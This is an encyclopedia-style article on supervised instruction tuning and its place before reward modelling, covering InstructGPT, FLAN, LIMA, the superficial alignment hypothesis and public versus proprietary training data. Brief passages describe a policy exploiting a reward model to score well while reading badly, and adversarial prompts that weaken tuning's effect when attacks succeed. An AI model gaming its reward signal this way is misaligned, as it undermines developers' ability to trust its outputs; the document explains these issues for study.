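# Instruction tuning on public and proprietary data before reward modelling

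## Base models, instruction tuning and reward models

Supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the stage of building an AI assistant in which a developer trains a pretrained language model to reproduce example answers to instructions. The model already produces fluent text after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In the sequence that OpenAI made standard in 2022, SFT is followed by training on human preferences, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it to write more of the kind they prefer.

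The example answers can come from public datasets, from private data that the developer made or bought, or from other models, and developers often combine these sources. The choice also affects reward modelling, because the tuned model usually generates the answers that people compare.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it is given, including questions. The chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. After "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

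When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, listed similar requests about the theory of gravity, relativity and the big bang. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt had appeared on a random webpage.

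*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two more examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead of a story. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so a base model can answer, but not reliably.

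Training on preferences needs pairs of answers that a person can rank. Suppose an annotator gets two continuations of the Moon prompt, one a list of physics topics and the other a list of history topics. The annotator's choice would show which list they prefer, but not how to explain the Moon landing to a child. If one of the two is a real answer, the annotator will pick it, but the label then records only that answering is better than not answering, which written examples teach more directly. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Nvidia's software for this kind of training, calls SFT an important prerequisite because a base model without it is very unlikely to follow the user's instructions.

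OpenAI's customers did not often send instructions to the plain GPT-3 models, presumably because the models followed them so unreliably. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had their annotators write the first batch of instructions.

### One prompt through the classic sequence

The prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", which Lambert uses in *Lecture 2* of the textbook's companion course, can illustrate the whole sequence. The quantities below come from InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3.

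Instruction tuning starts with the base model and a set of prompts with good answers. For the sky prompt, a person writes a clear sentence in reply. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for this work and used about 13,000 prompts. Training then makes the base model more likely to produce the written answer after each prompt, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers the sky prompt with a sentence about the sky. Tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

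The developer then collects preference data by giving the sky prompt to the instruction-tuned model, which writes several answers. Lambert's example has two. One explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. An annotator marks the first as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make one item of preference data. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the full set covered 33,000 prompts. The labels are noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

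Developers then use the preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers. They usually start from a copy of the instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer so that it produces a single number instead of the next token. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. The finished reward model can score answers that no annotator has read, so people don't have to judge every answer written during the next step.

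That last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses the reward model, a set of prompts without answers (OpenAI used 31,000), and the instruction-tuned model, which is now called the policy. The policy writes a sentence about the sky, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in OpenAI's case) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

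The score only stands in for human judgement, and a policy that trains hard against it can find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy earns

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the instruction-tuned model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the instruction-tuned model to produce an answer, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β.

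The instruction-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) is used throughout this sequence. It generated most of the answers that OpenAI's contractors ranked. The reward model and the policy both start from it, and the penalty keeps the policy close to it. A habit the model learns from its example answers can therefore reach the final assistant in several ways.

OpenAI evaluated the full sequence by its contractors' preferences. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Models with instruction tuning alone beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, but models that also had RLHF did better still.

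Developers usually repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which teams keep updating the preference data and reward models. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3.

### From FLAN to the pipelines of 2026

Instruction tuning slightly predates its use as a step before reward modelling. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the term for an experiment at Google with 62 public research datasets, on tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, most of which phrased the task as an instruction, then trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on all the datasets and called the result FLAN. To see whether it had learned to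 follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets by type of task and tested each type on a model that had never trained on it. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When they removed the instructions from the training prompts, performance on unseen tasks fell substantially, so practice on many tasks does not explain the gain by itself.

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, through which customers send prompts to its models (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). To compare OpenAI's data with public data, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from FLAN and another on as many from T0, both public collections. Against GPT-3 tuned on OpenAI's 13,000 prompts, the FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons and the T0 version about 27%.

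The researchers attribute this largely to the kind of task. Classification and question answering dominate the research datasets because they are easy to grade, but they made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test somewhat favoured OpenAI's data because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the training prompts, though from different customers.

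Later recipes mostly kept instruction tuning and changed what follows it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. For the sky prompt, it raises the probability of the scattering answer relative to the vague one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The newsletter Interconnects attributed the choice of such methods in 2024 mostly to their simplicity for engineering teams.

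Preference labels no longer have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the preferred answer is simply the one from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer is the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

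Many pipelines of 2025 and 2026 also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as a maths problem with a known result or a program that must pass its tests. A fixed rule checks the answer, so no learned reward model is needed. The sky prompt cannot be used in this kind of training because no simple rule can distinguish a good explanation from a poor one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, says that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and training against a checker teaches judgement.

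Lambert and Timbers date the open version of this recipe (SFT, then DPO, then training on checkable tasks) to 2024. Ai2's Tülu 3 is the usual reference, and Olmo 3 follows the same order.

Doing SFT first is a convention, and some developers depart from it. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without SFT. A checker can find the occasional right answer in a base model's output, but an annotator would have little to compare. DeepSeek used R1-Zero mainly as a source of reasoning examples, though, and R1 itself began with SFT on them. In 2026, several developers trained specialist models after a shared SFT stage and then merged their skills into one model. Three sizes of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, even had SFT after reinforcement learning.

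### Three questions about where the answers come from

Instruction data tends to be described as either public or proprietary. Public data is data that anyone can download, whether people or models wrote the answers. Proprietary data is data that a developer made, bought or collected and has not released. These labels don't establish who wrote the answers or what the licence allows, although people often read them that way.

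OpenAI's comparison with FLAN shows how easily the effect of using proprietary data can be confused with the effect of the data's content. OpenAI's data was private, but it also consisted of full answers that contractors wrote to realistic requests, while FLAN recast research datasets. Data trains a model the same way whether or not it is public, so the advantage of OpenAI's data must have come from what its prompts and answers contained.

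Four examples fall in different places:

- More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the corpus that Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) released in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. It has 161,443 messages in 35 languages.
- Meta collected 27,540 annotations through vendors for *Llama 2* (2023) and kept them in-house.
- Ai2 released the instruction data for Tülu 3, about a million examples. It is mostly synthetic data, meaning that models wrote it, and Lambert names among them GPT-4o, a closed model that outsiders can use only through OpenAI's services.
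- A company can also generate answers with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and keep them private. Such models are now capable enough for the job: the developers of *K2-Horizon* generated their SFT data mainly with two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

| Data | Released? | Who wrote the answers? | What governs its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant conversations | Yes | Volunteers | The dataset's own licence |
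| Llama 2 annotations | No | People, through vendors | Meta's contracts with the vendors |
| Tülu 3 instruction data | Yes | Mostly models, some of them closed | The licences of its parts, and the terms of the models' providers |
| A company's private set from an open-weight model | No | A model | The licence of that model |

The last column is the most troublesome because several companies' terms forbid customers to train models on the outputs. Interconnects suggests that the companies added this restriction once they understood how valuable synthetic data was. Even open-weight models can carry such a term, as Meta's did until the company dropped it. It is less clear whether the term binds someone who never used the model and only downloaded the finished dataset.

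Some researchers avoid the doubt by choosing new data sources. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model has trained on, adapts the Tülu 3 recipe to permissively licensed sources.

A developer that relies on public data may still depend on answers that other companies' models generated or that someone else paid people to write. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses public SFT datasets, many of them unmodified, and no newly commissioned human annotation. The resulting model outperforms the public release of GLM-4.5-Air, which has the same base model, on every reported benchmark except one for creative writing. The pipeline has eight stages and includes reinforcement learning, so the public instruction data can account for only part of that result.

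## How supervised instruction tuning changes a base model

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on different text. The developer also chooses which tokens count towards the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### One training step

A base model receives one continuous string of tokens, with nothing to mark where a request ends and an answer begins. Developers therefore put every training example into a chat template. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of a dozen instruction datasets, uses a template with one special token before each user message, another before each answer, and an end marker after the answer. After training, the model produces the end marker when an answer is complete, and the software running the model stops there.

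In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues added a new token for the end of a turn, because pretraining might already have given the existing end-of-text token another meaning. Newer templates have more parts. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the company Upstage, describes four roles: system (standing instructions), user, assistant and tool (results returned by a program, such as a search engine). Its template also has a marker for the model's reasoning, which lets developers score the final answer separately and remove old reasoning from a long conversation. The template has to stay the same across training stages, and *Rufus-Air* lists this among the rarely reported details that made its pipeline work.

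The template joins all the turns of a conversation into one sequence, and the model trains on each answer given everything before it. A few conversations may be enough. Zhou and colleagues' model could hold a coherent conversation without training on any dialogues, and adding 30 handwritten ones to its training data improved this ability dramatically.

The developer then masks the text that the model should not learn to write, which usually means the system instructions, the user's messages and the tool results. The model still uses this text to predict the answer, but its predictions of the masked tokens don't affect the loss. For the sky prompt, only the sentence about scattered light counts toward the loss. The Rufus-Air mixture had 44.5 billion tokens before masking, of which 27.0 billion counted.

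Training examples vary greatly in length, but hardware works best on full sequences of a fixed size, so developers pack several examples end to end into each sequence. Meta packed examples into sequences of 4,096 tokens for *Llama 2*, and Amazon's team used sequences of 128,000 tokens for Rufus-Air.

With the text in place, the model assigns a probability to every token, and the loss is

L = − Σ m_j · log p(t_j | t_1, …, t_{j−1})

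Here t_j is the token at position j, and m_j is 1 for a token in an answer and 0 for a masked one. The loss is therefore the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer tokens.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, for a total of about 2.30. This total is also the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, the probability the model gives the whole answer. At each position, the model gets the earlier tokens of the example answer as context, even where it would have written something else, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes during this training.

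The training algorithm then computes how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. When the example token has probability p, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p. In the example, 1 − p is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.2, so the least expected token gets the largest push. If repeated updates raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 1.31.

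Each update averages over a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In 2023, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 for two epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of 64 and an initial learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 2026 run for Rufus-Air was much larger, with three epochs over nine million examples, 4,096 sequences per batch and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The average loss per token in that run fell from 0.84 at the first step to 0.42 at the end of the first epoch and 0.34 at the end of the third. Over the same period, the probability the model gave a typical answer token rose from about 43% to about 71%. However, its scores on held-out tests stopped improving within the first epoch. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar on a far smaller scale. The loss on held-out text did not track the quality of the answers, so they chose their checkpoint by hand using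 50 development prompts.

### What imitation can and cannot convey

Each written answer demonstrates facts, tone, layout, length and where to stop. But the loss only measures the probability the model assigns to that answer, which may not reflect the quality of the answers the model generates itself.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on preference training, pointed out that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Suppose the example answer is "The tower opened in 1889", and the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to both "opened" and "1889". It does so for "opened" because several other verbs would fit as well, and for "1889" because it assigns a higher probability to a wrong year. Each token adds 1.39 to the loss, although a reader would only mind the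 wrong year.

The loss also doesn't compare answers. Training on a good explanation of why the sky is blue makes that explanation more likely, but a vague answer about light and the atmosphere never appears, and nothing marks it as worse than a third answer or better than a false one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an open-ended question can have many acceptable answers, and that a rater can often say which of two is better without being able to write the ideal one.

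Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the tuned Llama 2 model and found that the model's were often competitive. They concluded that they could move annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared imitation with preference training on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT, using answers from Qwen models of several sizes. Imitation helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one in training, while preference training helped even when the preferred answers came from a weaker model. Preference training with preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model gave larger gains than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model. The comparison somewhat favours preference training, because the researchers picked the best-performing preference dataset at each level of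 strength.

Imitation also can't teach a behaviour that the example answers never contain because, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, the loss itself provides no way to discover one. The paper also notes that the loss doesn't depend on where the answers come from, so imitating answers from a more capable process can bring out behaviours that the base model rarely or never produces. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether those behaviours were already in the base model.

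### LIMA and the case for elicitation

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform style.

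Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

Ties count in LIMA's favour in these figures, which measure how much people liked single answers to mostly open-ended requests. Many test prompts also resembled the training data. In a sample of 50, 43 had a training example with a related format. For 20 prompts without one, 80% of the answers still met the request, so LIMA was not merely copying formats it had seen.

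In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the tokens in a chat model's answers with its base model's choices. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

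They repeated this on three pairs of base and tuned models. In two of the pairs, the tuned model had SFT without RLHF. Only 5–7% of the tokens in the tuned models' answers were outside the base model's top three predictions, and many of these were stylistic words such as "However" and "Here", or words that begin a refusal. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. In one example, the base model could answer a question about dogs with "Chihuahua" once it was given the chat model's polite opening.

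It seems clear from this that the base model already has most of the knowledge. But the low percentages don't mean that tuning has little effect. The base model gets the chat model's opening words as context, and without them it might have written a list of further questions. Changing a single token can also change the result of a calculation.

Lin and colleagues got such openings without training by putting three carefully styled examples and some general instructions in the prompt. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B matched or beat Mistral's instruction-tuned version on their evaluation. *Nudging* (2024) found that tuned and base models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. This is consistent with the idea that tuning selects among continuations that were already plausible under the base model.

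*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning. It describes s1-32B, a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning after SFT on 1,000 examples, and concludes that the tuning taught the model to set out reasoning it could already do. The paper infers this from the small amount of data, which does not by itself rule out that the examples taught the model something new.

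*The Imitation Game* (2026) compared tokens on reasoning and maths tests and found that a substantial part of what SFT changed was what the model said and how it presented it, not only how it reasoned.

### The case for building abilities

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples.

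GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers on the maths and multi-step questions by type of error, to show what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

They also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens LIMA's evidence that 1,000 examples are sufficient, because that evidence relied on the same kind of preferences.

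It is less clear that the extra examples built a new ability, because accuracy would rise in the same way if the model needed thousands of examples to use an existing skill reliably. One of the paper's results suggests that tuning elicited an existing skill. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. Tuning on multi-step questions raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%, even though the tuning data contained no newer information.

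Rufus-Air's developers make the strongest claim for SFT, calling it "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". They say that later reinforcement learning refines the broad abilities that SFT established. They used nearly 60,000 times as many tokens as LIMA, including many long solutions written by reasoning models.

Their main evidence is a comparison between the checkpoint after SFT and the public release of GLM-4.5-Air, which also had reinforcement learning:

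| Test | What it measures | Rufus-Air after SFT | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| IFBench | Following checkable instructions | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 90.8 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 68.2 | 73.9 |

SFT alone clearly produced a strong model. But the developers did not test the base model that the two share, so the comparison cannot show how much SFT added or whether the base model could have done as well with a good prompt. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and repeated tests of the SFT checkpoint on the 2025 problems differed by 4.6 points.

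The report's wording isn't settled either. Its SFT section says this stage "elicits much of the model's capability", and the report acknowledges that some of its conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time).

### How much information a base model needs

Part of the trouble is that LIMA never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

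C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or additional weights, all compressed, along with the code to apply them. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers tried many programs and recorded how well each did for its length. On GSM8K, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that.

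They also compared checkpoints from different points in training. The best score they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, but reaching 67.6% took about 5 million bits. Using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the finished model's score. In their account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training (everything after pretraining) lets the model reach it with fewer bits.

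This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. Even if a few hundred bytes are enough for good scores on a task, the highest scores may require much more information, so continued improvement with more data does not refute this form of the hypothesis.

Some results are harder to describe as elicitation. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best maths score rose from 58.4% after pretraining to 82.8% after post-training. None of the researchers' methods raised the base model's score to that level, even with programs of several gigabytes. The post-training data included GSM8K's training examples, which may explain part of the gain, and an undiscovered, better program might close some of the gap. Olmo 3's post-training also goes beyond SFT, so the checkpoint comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT.

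The dispute therefore depends a good deal on what counts as already having an ability. If a short prompt brings out good performance, "elicitation" is a fair description, as it is for LIMA's chat style and much of grade-school maths. The term explains much less if the base model needs megabytes of examples, or stays below the tuned model whatever researchers try. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers another formal way to separate teaching from elicitation, and leaves a more precise empirical study of the distinction to further work.

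### Measuring the effect inside the model

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured what fine-tuning contributes while a model processes a prompt. A typical language model passes a running state through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. *TuCo* splits each addition in two. The pretraining component is what the corresponding layer of the base model outputs when given the tuned model's state. The fine-tuning component is the tuned layer's output minus the pretraining component.

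They then add up each component over all layers, for the last token of the prompt, and compute

tuning contribution = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖F‖ and ‖P‖ are the sizes of the fine-tuning and pretraining totals. If the sizes are 1 and 9, the tuning contribution is 0.1.

Tuning's contribution was higher for chats than for ordinary web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89% of the time. Three kinds of adversarial prompt lowered the contribution, and in most of the models tested it was lower still when the attack succeeded. The base model's behaviour evidently remains after tuning, and some prompts bring it back.

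The researchers also weakened or strengthened the fine-tuning component by up to 25%. Strengthening it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, choosing the best strength for each subject improved average scores by 1.0% to 2.7%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning thus affects opinions and test answers as well as phrasing. Several of these models also had preference training, so the measurements cover more than SFT. A large component could also reflect either a new skill or a strong push towards using an existing one.

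Studies of where the changes happen mostly favour the view that SFT elicits abilities the base model already has. According to the review in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT sharpens the model's attention to instructions and changes how confident it is in its responses, but does not change where it stores facts. According to work the review cites, the final layers matter most for following instructions, and forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes hallucinations worse. This is a reason for caution about using SFT to fill gaps in the base model's knowledge.

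*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a different model can damage a model's capabilities, and that mixing in harmless on-policy data (text the model itself wrote) preserves them. A later round of harmless SFT can leave capabilities intact but erase a behaviour taught in an earlier round, so a developer who checks only capability benchmarks would miss the loss.

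## How developers have combined public and proprietary instruction data

The sources of instruction data changed across six documented recipes from 2022 to 2026. In the first two, people wrote the answers and the developer kept them private. In the other four, models wrote most of the answers, and most of the developers either released their data or used existing public data.

### Private answers written by people

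Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to write three kinds of prompt for OpenAI's first batch of instructions: varied tasks of their own choosing, instructions that each came with several example questions and answers, and prompts matching uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API.

OpenAI tuned an early model on the answers and offered it in the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Most of the later prompts came from customers using that page. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed, and it left out data from customers using the API in finished products. It also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one customer and filtered out personal information. Contractors who had done well on a screening test then wrote the answers.

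To test whether it could have skipped this work, OpenAI compared its model with versions of GPT-3 trained on a million examples from FLAN or T0, two public collections. It gave the public versions some help by keeping whichever checkpoint of each scored highest with its reward model. Contractors then rated the models' responses to requests from OpenAI's customers on a seven-point quality scale. Both public versions scored above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a carefully chosen prompt, but below the model trained on OpenAI's much smaller set.

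The finished InstructGPT model beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%. These figures include the effect of RLHF, so the comparison with the SFT model is the better test of the data.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in tasks and to the inputs in research datasets, which are rarely as varied as the ones real users type. They still expect that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both public data and user data, because research tasks are also instructions that a model should be able to follow.

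The same team of contractors wrote training answers and judged the results, which weakens the comparison. A separate group that had produced no training data ranked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in much the same way, so the result probably reflects more than the first team's preferences.

For *Llama 2*, Meta began SFT with public data, an enlarged version of FLAN that it had already used for the first Llama models. It judged that many other third-party datasets lacked diversity and quality, particularly for dialogue, so it set aside millions of their examples and paid vendors for new ones. It collected several thousand at first and stopped at 27,540, because tens of thousands seemed to be enough for a high-quality result. None of the data came from Meta's users.

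The annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer, and this kind of annotation taught the model both how to help and when to refuse. In one published example, the user asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. In another, the user asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the annotator's answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

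Meta also found that data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different performance in the tuned model. The paper gives no figures and does not say what the better vendors did differently, but the finding suggests that proprietary data can vary widely in quality, even when vendors are paid for human-written answers. Meta recommends checking data even when it comes from a vendor. One of its own checks compared 180 handwritten answers with the model's.

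Meta did not reject public data at every stage. When it trained its reward models, it kept public preference datasets alongside its own.

### Generating most of the data

According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), public datasets with permissive licences were becoming inadequate for training the best models, and good human data was slow and expensive to collect. Nvidia therefore used a pipeline to generate over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. It used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training.

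The pipeline started with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Nvidia asked it for broad topics and subtopics of each, then added some by hand, for a total of about 3,000. The model then wrote questions about these topics, such as "What is machine learning?" The first questions tended to be very short, so Nvidia had the model make them more detailed and specific. Similar steps produced writing tasks. For maths and programming, Nvidia seeded the prompts with about 17,000 maths keywords and 12,000 Python keywords. Some prompts also included conditions that a program can check, such as a three-paragraph limit.

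Nvidia turned each prompt into a conversation by having a model alternate between playing the user and the assistant for three turns. It gave the simulated user an explicit personality and removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for...", which it thought real users would leave out. A reward model then scored each conversation, and Nvidia discarded those below a threshold. In the classic sequence, the reward model comes after SFT, but Nvidia built its reward model directly on the base model, so it could use human preferences to select SFT data.

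Nvidia also drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and had Mixtral answer both these real prompts and generated ones. The reward model rated Mixtral's answers to the real prompts as less helpful on average, which Nvidia took to mean that those prompts were harder and more complex.

Nvidia tuned an early version of its own model on data generated by Mixtral. That version outperformed Mixtral, and Nvidia used it to generate the data for the next round. The report concludes that a student model is not limited to its teacher's performance. However, Nvidia's base model was already better than Mixtral's, and the report credits the gains to both the stronger base and the better data. The result can also be reconciled with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which found that imitation helped only if the answers came from a stronger model. That experiment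 started from a model that had already been through SFT, while Nvidia's base models still had to learn to act as assistants.

Nvidia added several public datasets for particular skills, including questions about tables and financial reports, calls to software tools, and conversations in which the user tries to lead the assistant off topic. It also generated questions that the model could not answer by itself, for example because they needed internet access, and paired them with answers explaining this. Nvidia used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones in two separate SFT stages, so the 10,000 human-annotated examples were about 1% of the SFT data.

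### Public prompts with answers from closed models

Ai2 wanted a recipe that it could publish in full. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, reviewed public datasets by hand and added new ones where they found gaps. This gave them a pool of 23.3 million prompts, of which they used 939,344 for SFT:

| Skill | Prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | New generated problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
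| Coding | 142,275 | Evol CodeAlpaca, new generated Python tasks |
| General chat | 116,872 | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Multilingual tasks | 100,000 | Aya |
| Following exact instructions | 29,980 | New generated prompts |

About 285,000 of these prompts, or 30%, came from a method meant to stop a model from repeating the same few problems. The researchers took about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked GPT-4o to base each problem on one of them. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to the maths problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

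Tülu's developers generally kept existing answers to prompts if a person or a leading model had written them. From WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they used only the conversations with GPT-4. When a weaker model had written the answers, they had GPT-4o write new ones. They removed answers with information about models or their developers, presumably so that Tülu would not identify itself as another company's product.

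No Robots and OpenAssistant, the two datasets of chat answers by paid or volunteer writers, supplied 16,632 prompts, less than 2% of the mixture.

Ai2's mixture also included about 90,000 FLAN examples to help with knowledge recall, and relied on WildChat and other sources for conversation. This is close to the combination that Ouyang and colleagues had recommended. OpenAI had found FLAN a poor substitute for customers' requests, and Meta had switched from it to dialogue data.

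### Two recipes from September 2026

*Rufus-Air* relies on public data more completely than any of the earlier recipes, drawing all 9,014,929 of its SFT examples from 17 public datasets. Amazon's team kept the released answers, converted the datasets to one format, repaired faulty records, and removed examples that were too long or overlapped with benchmarks. They wanted a recipe that teams outside the largest laboratories could reproduce.

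The answers had already been generated elsewhere, and their recorded sources are largely open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. People wrote many of the underlying problems, which came from mathematics competitions, programming contests and bug reports for public software projects.

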